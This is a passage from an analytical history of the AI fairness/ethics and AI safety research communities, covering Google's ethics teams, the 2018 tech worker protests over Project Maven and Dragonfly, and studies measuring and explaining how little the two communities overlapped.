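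Google then put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI, *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* reported. The company also promised to double the number of people working on AI ethics. A year later, it said its teams were still growing but would not give figures, according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022). Hanna, who had left that February for a research institute founded by Gebru, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened".

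In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind (Hassabis 2023). In early 2025 the new company still had separate councils for the two kinds of concern. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, which checks projects against Google's AI principles, and an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds*.

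Below the councils, some fairness and safety work had been combined. By 2026 a 90-person responsibility team at Google DeepMind was testing models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and studying how chatbots affect their users. In August, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported a wider leadership change. Later that month Google prepared to move the responsibility team out of the lab that builds its most advanced models. Some team members feared the move would harm their work, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

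## The technology worker protests of 2018

The fairness and safety teams inside AI companies could advise, but managers decided which customers to serve. In 2018 thousands of employees at Google and other companies tried to change those decisions by signing petitions, refusing work and walking out. Meredith Whittaker, who had co-founded AI Now while working at Google, helped lead them. The safety community campaigned against autonomous weapons that year, but mostly through open letters and pledges. Some of its best-placed members preferred to influence companies through their senior leadership.

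### Project Maven

In 2017, Google became a subcontractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to label objects in drone footage. Most of its staff learned about the work only in early 2018, when a colleague wrote about it on the company's internal social network, according to *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019). The news site Gizmodo made the contract public in March. At a staff meeting that month, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid military work asked how she could tell management that the project was unacceptable. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, replied that being able to ask the question there already gave her a powerful voice.

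Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract and promise that the company would never build "warfare technology". More than 3,100 people had signed the letter by 4 April, when Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported on it for the New York Times, and the total eventually reached nearly 5,000. Fortune (2018) reported in May that about a dozen employees had resigned.

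A much smaller group may have had more leverage. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes nine influential engineers who refused Google's request to build an "air gap", a physical separation between machines holding government data and all the others. Google needed it to compete for secure government contracts. Maven was worth only $9 million, but many people saw it as a trial run for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon contract for cloud computing.

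AI specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year at the time. If replacing one cost a year's pay, a dozen resignations would have cost Google roughly $3.6 million to $6 million, a large part of what Maven was worth. Matching the value of JEDI would have taken at least 20,000 resignations. But the nine could put Google's bid for JEDI at risk if the company could not easily compete without what they refused to build.

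In June Google announced that it would not renew the Maven contract. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Pichai later played down the protest. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said, explaining that he had listened to the people who were building AI. Dozens of senior engineers had signed the letter, so the signatories and the people building AI may well have overlapped. Google continued to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, but in October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI.

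### Dragonfly, the walkout and other companies

In August The Intercept revealed Dragonfly, a Google project to build a search engine for China that would block information on subjects such as human rights. Employees wrote another open letter. Two of them complained in an e-mail, quoted by Belfield, that fighting one dubious project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, was among those who quit. Google said the project was only exploratory, and by the end of the year it had told everyone working on it that they would be reassigned.

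The largest protest was over Google's handling of sexual harassment, not AI. On 1 November some 20,000 of its employees and contractors walked out in 50 cities. The New York Times had reported that the company paid a former executive, Andy Rubin, $90 million when he left, despite an accusation of misconduct that Google considered credible. Rubin disputed the report. Google later stopped requiring employees to take disputes with the company to private arbitration, but it did not give workers a seat on its board, which the organisers had also demanded.

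At other companies the main issue was immigration. While the Trump administration was separating migrant families at the border, more than 650 Salesforce employees asked their company to reconsider its contracts with the border agency. Microsoft employees protested their company's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). At Amazon, about 500 employees asked the company to stop selling face recognition to the police and to stop hosting businesses that helped ICE.

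The Amazon employees' letter drew on a report by the ACLU and came four months after Gender Shades, the study of commercial face analysis presented at the first FAT* conference. Amazon did not suspend police use of its face recognition until June 2020, after mass protests over the murder of George Floyd. Boag and colleagues credit years of scholarship and activism with making that choice seem safe to the company. They may be right, but research, petitions and street protests all preceded the decision, and their effects are hard to separate.

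### Who took part

Whittaker took part in the resistance to both Maven and Dragonfly and was one of seven organisers of the walkout. In its 2018 report, AI Now asked technology companies to protect conscientious objectors, whistleblowers and employees who organise. In a farewell note to colleagues, which GoogleWalkout published as *Onward! Another #GoogleWalkout Goodbye*, Whittaker wrote that she had spent years presenting evidence to the company, but had come to think that her place "at the table" mattered mainly because it made the debate look inclusive. She also wrote that centralised power has rarely given way without collective action.

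Academics supported Google's employees with their own letter, *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*. It came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars who oppose autonomous weapons. Lucy Suchman, the anthropologist who had questioned care robots at the first AI Now symposium, was one of the letter's three authors.

The letter combined arguments from both communities. Suchman and her co-authors wrote that the drone programme's practice of counting adult men as militants raised questions of bias that more accurate image analysis would not resolve. They also feared that commanders who came to trust the software would cut back human review, until drones could kill without meaningful human control.

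By 25 June the letter had 1,179 signatures. The first hundred include Kate Crawford, Frank Pasquale and the machine learning researcher Hal Daumé III. They also include Yoshua Bengio and Bart Selman, who five years later signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Bengio is a doubtful example of a safety researcher in 2018, since he had earlier expected growing complexity to stall machines' progress. None of the first hundred listed MIRI, CHAI or the Future of Humanity Institute as an affiliation.

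That absence is weak evidence of opposition. Many of the early signatories were sociologists, anthropologists and media scholars from Suchman's own field. The founders of FAT/ML, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, are not among the first hundred either, yet Hardt publicly supported Whittaker the following year. In a comment reprinted by Packt Hub, he wrote that what happened to her at Google would be "a gauge for the wellbeing of the entire field". The Future of Life Institute, one of the safety community's main institutions, did back the protest. In *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military*, it described the employees' concerns sympathetically and invited readers to sign.

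### Pledges and a seat at the table

The Future of Life Institute had been organising against autonomous weapons since 2015, when it published an open letter that about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed. A second letter in 2017 was addressed to the United Nations forum discussing a ban. In April 2018 some 50 researchers promised to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed one of its centres was developing such weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not develop them. In July the institute released a pledge whose signatories, including DeepMind and Demis Hassabis, promised to "neither participate in nor support" the making or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

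This approach has an advantage over a petition to one employer. When Google gives up a contract, the Pentagon can hire another company. A treaty would bind governments, and a widely signed pledge would leave fewer companies to hire. But campaigners had not obtained a treaty, and nobody could enforce the pledge. The pledge was also narrower than the employees' demands. Maven's software labelled images for human analysts, so a company could arguably have signed the pledge and kept the contract.

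Hassabis also believed in influence from inside. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis said the terms of DeepMind's 2014 sale to Google ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology. Hassabis later told his biographer that he wanted to be "at the table" when a safety issue came up. The best argument for this approach is that an insider can object before a company signs a contract, while a petition usually comes afterward. Abdalla (2025) is sympathetic to far more disruptive tactics, but accepts in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* that people who leave lose access to information and decision-makers.

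Whittaker and Hassabis used the same phrase and drew opposite conclusions from it, but their positions were very different. Hassabis could set conditions because Google wanted to buy his company, while Whittaker was one of about 100,000 employees and needed many of the others to act with her. Neither method was exclusive to one community, since fairness researchers on Google's and Microsoft's ethics teams also worked through official channels, and the KAIST boycott was a collective refusal to work.

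### Google's ethics council

In 2019 Google appointed an external council to advise it on AI ethics. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Employees published an open letter against her appointment, and Whittaker criticised it publicly. The ACLU called James "a transphobic reactionary". Google disbanded the whole council in April.

There was a case for keeping the council, since outsiders do not depend on Google for promotion and members with different politics might notice different problems. But Google had chosen the members itself, and the protesters did not accept that James, whom they considered hostile to transgender people, should help judge systems that might harm them. The protesters succeeded in removing James, but Google also lost a source of outside advice.

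Later that month Whittaker and another organiser of the walkout, Claire Stapleton, accused Google of retaliating against them. Whittaker said the company had told her she could stay only if she gave up her work on AI ethics and at AI Now. Stapleton said Google had demoted her and reversed the demotion only after she hired a lawyer. Fortune (2019) reported that Google denied retaliating. Both women left that summer, by which time four of the walkout's seven organisers had resigned, according to Wired.

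Whittaker continued to pressure employers through AI Now. In September, as Silicon Republic noted, the institute published ten questions about ethics and equity for students to ask technology companies that wanted to hire them. Hassabis had recommended something similar in May, saying that researchers should "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply.

### One AI community?

That shortage of talent is central to Belfield's explanation of the protests. He treats the weapons letters, the safety conferences and the revolt at Google as activism by a single AI community, and he defines bargaining power as the ability to make the other side pay for failing to agree. Of the five conditions he considers, he thinks four favoured the employees:

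- Companies such as Google depend on public goodwill and on products that need constant maintenance.
- Skilled staff are hard to replace.
- Demand for them exceeded supply.
- Many were willing to act. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers.

The fifth, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers, because few technology workers belonged to unions and many had signed nondisclosure agreements.

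Belfield also describes the dispute over military AI as a game with three players. Company managers and the government assumed they could make a deal between themselves, but they needed employees to do the work, which gave employees a veto. This explains how people with no formal authority could stop Maven. The account also shows that Crawford, Bengio and the Future of Life Institute could all support the same demand, which a history of two separate communities can miss.

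Treating them as one community has drawbacks, however. Site reliability engineers, who keep Google's most important services running, led much of the organising there, and most were not AI researchers. The walkout was about harassment. Abdalla counted 153 actions by Google and Microsoft workers reported in American newspapers. Of these, 28 per cent concerned matters such as pay and employment status, twice the share that concerned war or Palestine. Boag and colleagues object that Belfield relies on a handful of famous cases and does not convincingly explain why some campaigns succeed and others fail. Belfield also says little about the disagreement between Whittaker and Hassabis over whether employees should organise against management or trust the right people to join it.

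### Leverage since 2018

Belfield warned that employees would lose power if the supply of talent caught up with demand. Abdalla finds that reported protests peaked in the late 2010s and that successes have since become rarer. Newspapers may simply have covered fewer protests, but companies have also adapted, for example by signing contracts that don't allow them to cancel in response to pressure from workers.

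Google removed its promise about weapons from its AI principles in February 2025. In spring 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal, later rising to around a thousand, but that this time Google did not back down. A former engineer who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened employees and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepMind staff responded by trying to form a union.

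The same negotiations produced the best evidence of influence by company leaders. Anthropic, an AI company led by Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, refused the Pentagon's terms, and the government labelled it a "supply chain risk". But Amodei ran the company, whereas at Google the deal went ahead with no binding limits on autonomous weapons even though Hassabis and the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had both signed the 2018 pledge.

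Turner, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, had sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for stricter terms and urged Dean to threaten to resign. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, and he is only guessing that Dean did not make the threat. He left in June 2026 after concluding, much as Whittaker had seven years earlier, that "a seat at the table" does not work. He now wants binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

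## How much the two communities overlapped

By 2019 the two communities had separate institutes, conferences and company teams, and the speaker lists of events they both attended had few names in common. But two small groups in a large field will share few members even if nothing keeps them apart, so the size of the overlap needs checking before anyone tries to explain it. Communities can overlap in three ways:

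- **Shared members:** the same person takes part in both.
- **Joint papers:** people from each community write together.
- **Citation:** papers from one community refer to work from the other.

The two communities could overlap in one way without overlapping in others. Crawford and Calo, for example, cited *Superintelligence* in *Nature* only to criticise the kind of response it represented.

The evidence for 2014–2019 is poor. The large studies of joint papers and citations start in 2018 or 2020, so the evidence for earlier years is mostly programmes, attendance lists and biographies.

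### Where to draw the line

Any count of the overlap depends on who qualifies as a safety researcher. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) searched three databases for papers published between 1985 and 2019. It treats fairness, like value alignment and reward hacking, as a branch of technical AI safety, and AI ethics as another branch of the same field. Under this scheme nearly everyone at FAT\* counts as a safety researcher, so the overlap is almost complete by definition.

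Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* defines safety research very differently. It covers research on the safety of "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly, and concentrates on 17 organisations, including MIRI, CHAI and the Leverhulme centre. It includes a paper only if concern about such AI motivated it, and leaves out any paper that someone would probably have written anyway. That rule excludes most fairness research, even where it uses the same mathematics as safety research.

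Riedel and Deibel admit that judging motives is subjective. Motive is still the better guide to whether two groups mixed, because the scheme of Juric and colleagues would merge the groups even if their members had never met. The database also gives an idea of the field's size, with 73 technical safety papers in traditional formats from the 17 organisations in 2019, compared with 41 papers in that year's FAT\* programme.

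### People who worked in both

Smitha Milli of CHAI is the clearest case of overlap from these years. She helped run a reliability workshop and presented papers at FAT\*. Adrian Weller's link to the fairness community is looser because it came through interpretability and social policy rather than research on discrimination.

Jess Whittlestone and Ovadya wrote a 2019 paper on when AI researchers should withhold results. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes that paper's advice to weigh "malicious use vs. concentration of power". The advice pairs a typical worry of the safety community with one that many fairness researchers shared. Thomas Krendl Gilbert co-wrote Dean and colleagues' comparison of the two fields, but it did not appear until 2021.

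Several senior people, such as Mustafa Suleyman and Cynthia Dwork, advised or spoke to the other community. Advising an institute takes much less time than doing its research, so these cases show that the communities' leaders could meet, but not that they worked together. The known cases also can't show how many people took part in both communities, because less prominent people leave fewer records.

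### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose membership of each community were a random draw from machine learning researchers. The figures below are illustrative, though all three have some basis. FAT\* (2018) expected over 450 people at its first conference. The Alignment Forum opened later that year with 50 to 100 members, and nearly 8,000 researchers had attended NIPS in 2017. Each of 100 Forum members would then have a 450 in 8,000 chance of also being at FAT\*, so the expected number in both groups is

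450 × 100 / 8,000 ≈ 5.6.

A random draw would put between 2 and 10 people in both groups about 95 per cent of the time. A handful of shared members is therefore no evidence of a barrier by itself. But the answer depends heavily on the pool:

| Pool from which both groups come | Size | Expected in both |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers already worried about AI's harms (hypothetical) | 2,000 | 22.5 |
| People at a large machine learning conference | 8,000 | 5.6 |
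| The same, plus lawyers and social scientists (hypothetical) | 20,000 | 2.3 |

Five shared members will seem surprisingly few to readers who expect people worried about one harm of AI to be more likely to worry about another, and who therefore prefer the smallest pool. The number will seem rather high to those who consider FAT\* partly a law and social science conference.

The test also needs an observed number to compare with these, and the known cases do not provide one. Researchers could get it with fairly little work by matching the names of the 918 people whom Laufer and colleagues e-mailed about FAccT against the authors in Riedel and Deibel's database. Even an exact count would show only whether the overlap was unusually small, not whether the cause was hostility, different training or lack of time.

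### Joint papers

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve groups of conference proceedings between 2020 and 2025. They linked any two people who had written a paper together and found that 83.1 per cent of the links were between people in the same community.

Roytburg and Miller assigned people to communities by keywords, using 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "disparate impact". A paper's score is its safety matches divided by all its matches, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75. An author's score combines the scores of all their papers. Roytburg and Miller called scores of 1 and 0 "pure" and everything in between "mixed". They then dropped people with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors, 51 per cent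 of whom were mixed.

Half the regular authors use both vocabularies, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the field is 83 per cent segregated. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 per cent as links between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but their scoring rule makes this very unlikely. A paper's keywords count towards the score of everyone who wrote it, so a pure safety author can never have written with a pure ethics author. Any link between the communities must therefore involve someone who uses both vocabularies, and the calculation apparently placed each of these mixed authors on one side or the other.

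The other published percentages support this reading. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' links and 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' links stayed within the group. All three figures fit a network with only two labels, in which every 100 links consist of about

- 47 between two safety authors
- 36 between two ethics authors
- 17 between one of each.

If the same authors had chosen partners without regard to field, about 51 of the 100 links would have stayed within a group. The gap between 51 and the observed 83 is large, but the scoring method inflates it. When two people have two papers each, a joint paper is half of each person's record and makes their scores more similar. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels were randomly shuffled, but this comparison does not remove the effect.

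The keywords are also debatable. "Interpretability" counts as a safety term, although the founders of FAT/ML were asking for interpretable classifiers in 2014. "Meaningful human control" counts as an ethics term, although the Future of Life Institute paid for research on it in 2015. The researchers tested the keyword lists on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The safety list matched 91 per cent of safety papers but also 41 per cent of the others. The ethics list matched 80 per cent of ethics papers and 56 per cent of the others. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, but the scores still came from the keywords.

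Roytburg and Miller's best-known finding is that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the communities, but their results table counts authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. A few prolific people hold most co-author networks together, so the concentration is very weak evidence that the link between safety and ethics is unusually fragile.

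The length of the chains is better evidence. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were assigned at random, which indicates a real but moderate separation. Only 15.0 per cent of ethics–ethics pairs were connected within five steps, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

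None of this can show when the gap arose, because the data begin in 2020 and could look the same whether the two communities had never mixed or had worked together until 2019. Only 510 of the 6,442 papers date from 2020, according to a chart in the conference version by Roytburg and Miller, so even that year has little weight in the results. They also left out preprints and anything that appeared only on a forum, which removes much of the safety community's characteristic work.

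Collaboration is still uneven. In a survey of 93 safety and ethics researchers, Bo and colleagues found that those in technical fields worked across disciplines less often than the rest. The survey team recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so the respondents were probably more open to such work than most researchers.

### Topics and citations

Laufer and colleagues' study of FAccT comes closer to the period, because two of the four conferences it covers took place in 2018 and 2019. They labelled 224 papers by topic, and a paper could have more than one. Fairness was a topic in 69 per cent of the papers, transparency and accountability in 26 per cent each, and "long-term impact" in 17 per cent.

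The full name of the last label in the code book is "Long-term/social impact". It covers people changing their behaviour in response to an algorithm, series of decisions, feedback loops, polarisation, and trust and disinformation, which was the most common subtopic. A predictive policing program that sends officers back to the same streets because they made arrests there before would belong here. Superintelligence is not among the subtopics, although the label's short name sounds like the safety community's subject.

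Laufer and colleagues also mapped the papers that FAccT authors cited and the papers that cited them, and used an algorithm to find clusters of papers that cited one another unusually often. The ten largest clusters included explainability, recommender systems and racial disparities, but none on AI safety or alignment. The citation data were incomplete, and a few safety papers could be part of a larger cluster such as explainability. Members still showed some interest in safety, which was among their answers when Laufer and colleagues asked which further values the conference should take up.

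Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to check whether AI ethics and safety papers mentioned each other's field. The ethics papers were all 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES between 2018 and July 2025. The 1,780 safety papers included preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The model found no mention of the other field in 75 per cent of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers, and most of the mentions it did find were brief.

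These figures also mostly describe later years. The study includes 942 papers from FAT\*, but the conference's first two programmes had only 58 between them. The study also counts every AIES paper as ethics, although AIES accepted work on AI safety too. Safety papers at AIES would naturally cite other safety research, so counting them as ethics may overstate how often ethics papers did so.

It is also unclear how much citation to expect between the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put 95.4 per cent of the papers under "disengagement", which they define as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields. But their scores don't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on biased loan decisions gets the same low score whether its authors despised safety research, had never heard of it or had no use for it. A comparison with another pair of neighbouring fields, such as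 fairness and computer security, would show whether 75 per cent is unusually high.

Few papers were openly hostile to the other field. Only 26 of the ethics papers and 6 of the safety papers rejected the other field's way of seeing the problem. Another 59, from both fields, tried to connect their concerns. Both the hostile and the connecting papers were much more likely than the rest to discuss moral reasoning or how a machine can learn what people want. None of them addressed how to make models robust to errors and attacks, while a fifth of the "disengaged" papers did.

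## Explanations of the separation

Figures on joint papers and citations measure the gap between the two communities but do not explain it. Researchers and critics have suggested six main causes: different priorities, different standards of evidence, separate careers, worries about reputation, politics, and the small size and newness of both groups. Several could have operated at once. The explanations conflict most over whether people joined a community because of what they already believed or came to share the beliefs of the people they happened to meet.

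### Near and distant harms

The usual explanation is that fairness researchers cared about harms that were already happening, while safety researchers cared about harms that might come later. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". He traced one strand of futurism to the principle that all human lives count equally, including those of people not yet born. Future people could vastly outnumber the living, so even a small chance of losing them all may outweigh a large present harm. Baum found it ironic that the same belief in equality leads others to oppose racial bias in the courts.

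A hypothetical donor can either correct a hospital's triage program, which would save 500 lives, or pay for research that lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a hundred million. With 7.5 billion people alive, the research saves 75 lives on average, so a donor who counts only the living should choose the hospital. If the donor also counts a trillion future people, the average rises to about 10,000 lives, and the donor should choose the research.

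But nobody can measure such a small change in probability. If the research lowers the risk by only one in ten billion, giving to the hospital does more good, even when future people count. If it lowers the risk by one in a million, it saves 7,500 of the people alive today in expectation, and the donor need not consider future generations. So two donors with the same morals can disagree about where to give because they disagree about the facts. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan thinks this is usually the case, and points out that people who worry about advanced AI generally expect it well before 2100 and do not rely on tiny probabilities.

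Time scale cannot be the whole explanation, because the safety community's institutions did not neglect all present-day problems. The Future of Life Institute's first grants covered weapons and automated trading, both present concerns, but not discrimination. Baum's presentists also include AI researchers such as Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who doubted that superintelligence deserved attention but were not fairness researchers. A preference for present problems may have led some people to join the fairness community, but many others with that preference did not join.

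Prunkl and Whittlestone argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four different questions. The table applies these questions to two papers from 2016.

| Dimension | Chouldechova's analysis of the COMPAS risk score | *The Off-Switch Game* |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: how advanced is the AI? | A score that courts already used | A robot that can reason about its own off switch |
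| Impacts: how soon do the effects come? | Immediately, in decisions about defendants | Mostly in the future |
| Certainty: how well does anyone understand them? | Fairly well, from recorded cases in one county | Poorly, since nobody knows whether real robots will satisfy the theorem's assumptions |
| Extremity: how large are they? | Serious for each defendant, but not a threat to humanity | Small for one robot and its owner, extreme for a superintelligence |

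The two papers differ greatly on the first three dimensions, but how much they differ on the last depends on which machine the reader has in mind. Other work is harder to classify. For example, Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from today's algorithms could have irreversible effects on inequality, a question that combines present capabilities with long-term impacts. They place AI Now at the near end of the scales for both capabilities and impacts. The Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, part of the safety community's network, mostly studied long-term impacts, but of systems ranging from current to very advanced ones. By this classification, the two institutes differed more consistently over how far ahead to study impacts than over which systems to study.

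Prunkl and Whittlestone also mention a moral belief, largely unrelated to time scale, that the worst-off people should come first. Someone who holds this belief is likely to work on social justice, however certain or extreme the other risks are. This explanation fits the Future of Life Institute's grants better than time scale does, because a fund can support work on present dangers without giving priority to the people society already treats worst.

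In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh treated the divide as a mistake. They argued that policies and collaborations developed for near-term problems could affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on near-term problems could use long-term researchers' forecasting. If they are right, the two communities' priorities gave them good reasons to talk, and a false belief that their problems were unconnected must be part of why they separated.

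Baum worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and the other four came from the Future of Humanity Institute or its sister centres at Cambridge. No founder of FAT/ML, Data & Society or AI Now helped write any of these papers. People who wanted to reconcile the two communities had a reason to describe the divide as a disagreement about timing, because that is easier to resolve than a disagreement about justice or power.

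### Standards of evidence

A person can accept that extinction would be far worse than biased lending and still refuse to work on preventing it, because no experiment could show whether the work was any good. Ng compared fears of hostile AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In the version Prunkl and Whittlestone quote, he asked how anyone could "productively worry" about a planet where no one had set foot.

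The safety community answered, as Soares and Fallenstein had, that the usual evidence, documented harm, might come too late. Whether it would depends on whether dangerous systems fail in small ways first. If they do, researchers can wait for those failures and learn from them, but if the first serious failure is irreversible, researchers who wait for documented harm will be unable to prevent it.

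Engineers had their own objection to fairness research, that a demand for justice or inclusion may be right but too vague to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the "scoping argument." It is unfair to Chouldechova, whose definitions are exact, but the difficulty is real for an engineer who has read an ethnography and wants to know what to change.

Differences of method alone cannot have caused the separation, because each community contained differences just as large. The FAT\* conference included both statisticians and anthropologists, with some friction, and the safety community included both MIRI's logicians and machine learning researchers at Berkeley. Chouldechova in fairness and Hadfield-Menell in safety both proved theorems about simple mathematical models. In their recent survey, Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers valued studies of human participants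 less than their colleagues did, but this is a difference between engineers and social scientists, and both communities had engineers.

The argument about evidence is better supported than the argument about methods. It implies that the gap should narrow once capable systems exist and researchers can test them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for such a trend. They converted each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that papers with similar meanings had similar lists, and compared the two fields' lists for each year since 2018. The fields have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper. They warn that AI writing tools may have produced some of the recent similarity by making prose more uniform.

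Even a genuine convergence would not show that evidence was the original obstacle, because people who disagreed about priorities should also converge as AI improves and distant harms become nearer. Most papers in each field still do not mention the other field, so the fields' topics have converged faster than their researchers have. Their methods also still differ, and those that involve the people affected by a system are common in the ethics papers but almost absent from the safety papers.

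### Careers and recruitment

One explanation is that people's beliefs about which AI problems mattered were largely a result of the community they ended up in. Two computer science students in 2015 could have been equally worried about AI, but one had a supervisor who went to FAT/ML, while the other read LessWrong, attended a workshop on reasoning and met someone from MIRI. Five years later they would probably have had different friends, employers and vocabularies, and each might have believed that the other was working on the wrong problem.

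Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues gave the fullest explanation of the safety side in a 2024 study of how that community produces knowledge. They described overlapping groups that had merged into one community with shared values and its own ways of deciding what is true. Web forums and career advice brought people in, and forecasts, research papers and prize competitions gave them shared work. A student could find the arguments, a mentor and a job without leaving this network. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the study as part of a small literature on the safety community, and say that no equivalent exists for the ethics side. Explanations of the ethics side therefore rest on much weaker evidence.

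Such boundaries can last even when people do not intend them. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish the definition people would give for a word from the one they follow in practice. Many safety researchers would probably agree that their field covers any effort to prevent harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in practice the field often treats bias and privacy as marginal. The boundary then affects what researchers read, whom they work with, and whom journalists and officials consult as experts.

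Alex Altair, an independent safety researcher, told Transformer that recruiting through acquaintances avoids the vetting needed for an unknown applicant, who is "literally a random person from the internet." Universities offered little alternative at first. Most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently, according to David Krueger, and Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared their suspicion to what people feel towards a religious recruiter. If departments would not hire safety researchers, that partly explains why a separate network of institutes formed.

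Several facts from 2014–2019 support the careers explanation. The two communities had separate institutions before people began accusing each other of distraction. Their fellowships and summer programmes drew on different people, and researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Jan Leike worked for several employers without changing communities. Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the barriers are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual", since the two fields share many topics. However, their co-authorship data cannot establish this, because people seldom write papers with colleagues whose views they reject, so disagreement would produce the same pattern as lack of contact.

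The main evidence against the careers explanation is that contact between the two communities often changed nothing. Crawford and Whittaker attended the Asilomar conference before they opened AI Now, and DeepMind employed both kinds of researcher. The contact may have come too late, since people with established colleagues and reputations had little reason to start again. But that version of the explanation depends on how early contact must come to make a difference, which nobody has tested.

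Funding reinforced the separate careers, since the two sets of institutes had mostly different donors. Open Philanthropy, which had added to Musk's grants for safety research, said that, other things being equal, it was more interested in developments that would affect more people more deeply, a preference that favours extreme risks. Its funding has since grown, and Transformer, a publication it supports, reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to transformative AI. But funding is unlikely to have caused the original separation. FAT/ML held its first workshop a month before Musk announced his gift, and MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were years older. Donors also tended to choose people who already shared their views, and technology companies funded both communities. The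 influence of funding remains an open question, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note, but the dates suggest that funding widened an existing gap.

### Reputation

AI researchers had learned to be careful about grand predictions. In the 1950s and 1960s, some of the field's founders expected machines to match human thought soon. When that did not happen, interest and optimism collapsed in an "AI winter", and most of the field turned to narrow, practical problems. Baum quotes the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who wrote in 2010 that his colleagues avoided work on more ambitious machines for fear that it would "risk losing our respectability". Baum adds that some researchers resent any mention of long-term AI because they expect hype to lead to another disappointment.

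Both communities had reason to protect their credibility by avoiding the other's subject. Fairness researchers needed judges, officials and computer science departments to take them seriously, and an association with superintelligence would have made that harder. The safety community wanted the attention of engineers and company leaders, some of whom might have dismissed an argument about racism as political activism. Russell told the Puerto Rico conference that his subject was not "Ethics of AI" but common sense, presenting it as a normal part of engineering.

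Nanotechnology had a similar division. Baum reports that a mainstream majority in that field wanted attention and money for existing technology at the expense of long-term, transformative possibilities. The parallel suggests that members of a new field may push more speculative colleagues aside to protect the field's standing, whatever the merits of their ideas. But the people who did this in nanotechnology were mainstream scientists, and Nilsson was describing ordinary AI researchers, so neither case shows that anyone in the fairness community avoided the safety community to protect a reputation.

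If concern for reputation was the main reason for the separation, people should have been more willing to meet in private than to cite each other in public, and secure professors should have crossed over more easily than students. Some evidence supports this. Crawford went to Asilomar, a closed meeting, and the eminent computer scientist Cynthia Dwork spoke at events on both sides. But Smitha Milli crossed over as a graduate student, when she presumably had more to lose. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* distanced itself from speculation about superintelligence and still named fairness as an important related problem, so a wish to look respectable could also draw safety researchers towards the fairness community.

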